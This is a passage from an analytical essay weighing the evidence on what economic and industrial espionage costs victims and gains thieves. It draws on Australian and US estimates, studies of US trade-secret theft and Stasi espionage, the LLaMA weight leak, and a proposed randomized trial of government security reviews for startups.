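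| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of businesses' intellectual property | A$1,901 million | Theft undoes the profit advantage that businesses with intellectual property rights have over others |
| Other costs of cyber incidents at businesses | A$1,194 million | The state-backed share of incidents in each industry matches international data |
| Theft of research from government, universities and charities | A$628 million | Thieves take 2.5% of research, a rate borrowed from plagiarism in journal submissions |
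| Malicious insiders at businesses | A$325 million | 2% of them work for a state |
| Cyber incidents and insiders at universities | A$40 million | British survey data and reports to intelligence agencies are a fair guide |
| Costs the report doesn't itemise | About A$8,400 million | Classified |

The last row includes cyber incidents at federal agencies and what governments, businesses and universities spend on protection. If Australia doubled its security spending, the "cost of espionage" could therefore go up even if thefts fell by half.

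The estimate for business secrets is based on a finding that companies with intellectual property rights are 1.6 times as profitable as those without them. The institute assumed that a theft removes this advantage, which would cut profits by 37.5%. But good companies tend to have both more patents and higher profits, and a company doesn't lose its patents or its skilled managers when somebody copies a file. More than 70% of the estimated loss is in mining, because mining companies make very large profits.

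The plagiarism rate is an even weaker basis, because a scientist who copies two paragraphs into a journal article has little in common with a spy who copies a missile design. The institute acknowledges that no credible figure exists for theft of research and explains why it chose the plagiarism rate, so readers can see where the number comes from.

Higginbottom (2025), in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up*, objects to the assumptions, the opaque data and ASIO's role in commissioning the study. These are fair complaints, particularly about the unpublished two-thirds. Higginbottom also objects to speculative scenarios, but the institute uses those, such as a week of sabotage costing nearly A$6 billion, in a separate estimate of "tens of billions" in losses that Australia may have prevented. The institute says the A$12.5 billion is conservative because most espionage goes undetected.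 That may be true, but some of the assumptions could easily make the figure too high, and nobody can tell which error is larger.

The example company would hardly appear in this estimate. The institute left businesses with fewer than 20 employees out of its figures for cyber incidents and insiders. It calculates losses from stolen secrets by multiplying a company's profit, and most startups have no profit, so even the theft of everything the example company owns could add nothing to the national total.

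### What American contractors report

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counts incidents instead of estimating financial losses. Its 2026 report includes about 2,900 incidents in which foreign actors appeared to be seeking contractors' information or technology, up from just over 2,700 a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of suspicious contacts that contractors reported fell from about 32,000 to 22,000.

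These figures don't show whether spying increased. Contractors may have sent in fewer harmless reports, which would explain why officials found an incident in 13% of them instead of 8%. Contractors may also have grown tired of reporting, in which case the agency missed incidents it would previously have caught. The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports serious, which is more than the number of incidents in its own report.

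Most of these incidents are approaches, such as an odd email or a request to visit a factory, and the count doesn't show how many led to a loss. It covers only cleared contractors and universities, so it is almost no guide to ordinary startups. The South Korean police figures cover small firms but don't include the amount of money lost.

### What happened to companies that lost secrets

Following individual companies avoids many of these problems. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal commercial secrets from American companies, using court records, government announcements and security firms' reports. China was the suspected beneficiary in 79% of them. The secrets reached somebody who could use them in 126 cases, and the other 38 attempts failed.

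Kao and Tadepalli compared the revenue and research spending of publicly traded victims, before and after the theft, with those of other companies in the same industry and year. Within five years of the theft, both had fallen by 40% to 50% relative to those companies, and they had not recovered after ten. Before the theft, the victims' revenue and research spending had followed the same path as their competitors'.

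The companies targeted in the 38 failed thefts did not decline, which is evidence against the possibility that thieves simply choose companies that are about to decline. The difference between these companies and those that lost their secrets is statistically clear for revenue, but not for research spending.

This is the best available evidence that theft does serious harm, though a fall of 40% is probably larger than a typical theft causes. Companies that catch thieves may be better managed, in which case they would have done better anyway. Revenue fell only among victims that claimed above-average damages in court. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because the secrets those companies lost were more important, but a company whose sales have collapsed also has good reason to claim more. American Superconductor lost its biggest customer around the time of the theft, and in this kind of comparison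 its whole fall in revenue would be counted as an effect of the theft.

The results for whole industries are harder to believe. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over ten years. Thefts from one or two companies are unlikely to have caused such a large fall, particularly since exports from China, the suspected beneficiary, showed no net gain. Something else, such as companies moving their factories abroad, probably explains much of the fall.

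The results are also hard to apply to startups, because more than half of the victims were among the three largest listed companies in their industry. A startup that lost 40% of its revenue might close, but many startups have no revenue. Harm to a startup would more likely take the form of a failed funding round or a low sale price, and nobody seems to have measured either across a large group of victims.

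### What East Germany gained from spying

The thief's gains are usually even harder to study, because spy agencies don't publish their results. East Germany is an exception, since a database of its secret police, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much stolen technology helped the East German economy. Their 2017 working paper of the same name describes the data in detail.

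The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff gave each item keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign items to 16 industries. They measured each industry's productivity (how much it produced from a given amount of labour and machinery) in both halves of Germany. They then checked whether the gap between East and West narrowed in the three years after an industry received more stolen information, accounting for patents and the initial gap.

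An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the flow of information from espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), which summarises the published version of the study. Without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate was equivalent to about 6%, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

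The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries where East Germany was going to catch up anyway. To check for this, Glitz and Meyersson looked only at information that could be expected from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi couldn't have placed with later trends in mind. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. The estimated effects were somewhat larger in both checks. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

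Most of the information was probably useless. The measured benefit came largely from the items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable", which were under 3% of those they rated. However, items rated low also seemed to help, while those rated merely "valuable" didn't. Industries where East Germany was already close to the West gained most, presumably because their engineers understood what they received.

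Espionage also weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulations, this loss cancelled roughly a quarter of the productivity that espionage would otherwise have added. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany still grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989, though without espionage it would have reached 562%. East Germany kept copying computers that Western companies were about to replace.

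East Germany's industrial espionage cost little compared with its benefit, which Glitz and Meyersson put at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service said its annual operating budget was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget may leave out salaries and other costs, but they would have to be enormous to make the spying unprofitable.

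The East German study found no measurable harm to West German productivity, probably because companies in the two countries rarely competed for the same customers. It is therefore weak evidence of what victims lose, but people have used it to estimate those losses anyway. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama that estimated the European Union's losses from cyber theft at up to €60 billion in economic growth. It notes that this estimate relies heavily on the East German study, which measured a thief's gain in a closed economy 30 years earlier.

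### Can a thief use what it steals?

Some scholars think stolen designs are worth much less than victims fear. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation "no longer saves time or money". Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, then the most advanced in the world. A century later, China was struggling to make fighter jets that rivalled America's. Drawings of a jet engine don't show how to make turbine blades that survive years of extreme heat, and a very small defect can destroy an aircraft. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine.

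The East German results partly support this, since stolen information helped least where engineers were furthest behind. But they also show that theft can help a thief who is already competent. This kind of barrier may also be temporary. Within a few years of the Gillis' article, China was fitting Chinese engines to its J-20 stealth fighters in place of Russian ones. China did acquire the skills, though how much espionage contributed is unclear.

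The argument applies poorly to model weights, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Within about a week, a programmer had published software that ran it on a laptop. The programmer had no help from Meta and didn't need to know how to train such a model.

Anyone who stole the example company's weights would also need the program that runs them, which is usually on the same server. With both, the thief could produce protein designs the same day on one rented chip. A very large model needs much more hardware, but a state or a big company can buy or rent it.

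The Gillis' argument applies better to improving the model, which takes data and know-how. Without them, the stolen copy gradually goes out of date, as East Germany's computers did. To turn a protein design into a medicine, the thief also has to make the protein, test it and run clinical trials, which takes laboratories and years of experience.

A founder can therefore take some comfort if an unskilled thief steals a manufacturing process, but not if a rival drug maker steals a model's weights. The rival already has the laboratories it needs, and would not have to pay to train a model or use someone else's.

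### Does protection work?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing companies that used the Secure Innovation guidance with similar companies that didn't. The same is true of Britain's part-funded security reviews, including their pilot. The published feedback consists of testimonials, which can't show whether a review prevented a theft.

Kao and Tadepalli found that companies kept growing like their competitors when attempts to steal from them failed, which is indirect evidence that protection is worth having. The finding doesn't show which measures stop theft, and some of the thieves failed because the police arrested them in time.

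There is more evidence for Cyber Essentials. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University used the networks of real small companies to assess its controls against 200 known software flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. They judged that the controls would wholly or partly protect against nearly all of them. This is good evidence about common attacks, but the study doesn't cover insiders, investors or a state that uses a flaw nobody else knows about.

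The British government also says that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The certificate can't explain all of that difference, because careful companies are more likely to get one. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and 1% of careful companies and 6% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified companies are careful, but only 30% of the others are, then 1.5% of certified companies and 4.5% of the others will claim. Certified companies would still make 67% fewer claims.

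Careless companies would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones to produce the full 92% in this way. That seems unlikely, so the certificate, or the work companies do to get it, probably prevents some claims. But insurance claims mostly follow ransomware and fraud, which victims notice. A company that never discovers a theft makes no claim, so the 92% is very weak evidence about espionage.

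### How to test the security reviews

The British reviews would be fairly easy to test, because the government can't review every company at once and reviewers already return after six months. Officials could draw lots among 400 eligible applicants, giving half their review immediately and the other half six months later. Because of the random draw, the two groups should be about equally careful at the start. Testers would assess both groups just before the second group's reviews, and every company would still get a review.

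Comparing the groups by counting reported thefts could make reviews look harmful even if they work, because reviewed companies may notice more of their thefts. Suppose a review halves the chance of theft in a year from 5% to 2.5%, and raises the share of thefts that companies notice from 20% to 60%. Each year, 1% of companies without a review would then report a theft, compared with 1.5% of reviewed companies.

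Thefts are also too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

companies, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. For 5% and 2.5%, n is about 900, so the trial would need 1,800 companies for a full year, even if it found every theft. Britain plans to review only up to 1,000 by 2029.

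The testers should instead measure how well each company resists a harmless attack. Companies would agree to this when they applied, without knowing the date. For example, an employee who knew about the test could upload a marked dummy file to a personal account, and the testers would record whether anybody asked about it within a day. They could also try a former employee's login, or pose as an investor and ask for technical files before signing anything. If 60% of companies without a review missed the upload and 45% of reviewed companies did, about 170 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Starting with 400 in total would allow for dropouts.

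The testers shouldn't know which companies have had a review, and they shouldn't be the original reviewers, who would want to find that their advice worked. Officials should choose the main test in advance and publish the result whatever it is. At £1,000 per company, the tests would cost £400,000, compared with £2.5 million in grants for 1,000 reviews.

This trial would show whether reviews make companies harder to steal from, but not how many real thefts they prevent. To measure that, the five governments could combine their companies into one trial of 1,800 and pay independent examiners to search every company's logs for thefts at the end of the year, whether or not the company suspected one. The searches would cost £9 million, at £5,000 per company, and would still miss thefts that leave no trace in the logs, such as an engineer memorising the training method.
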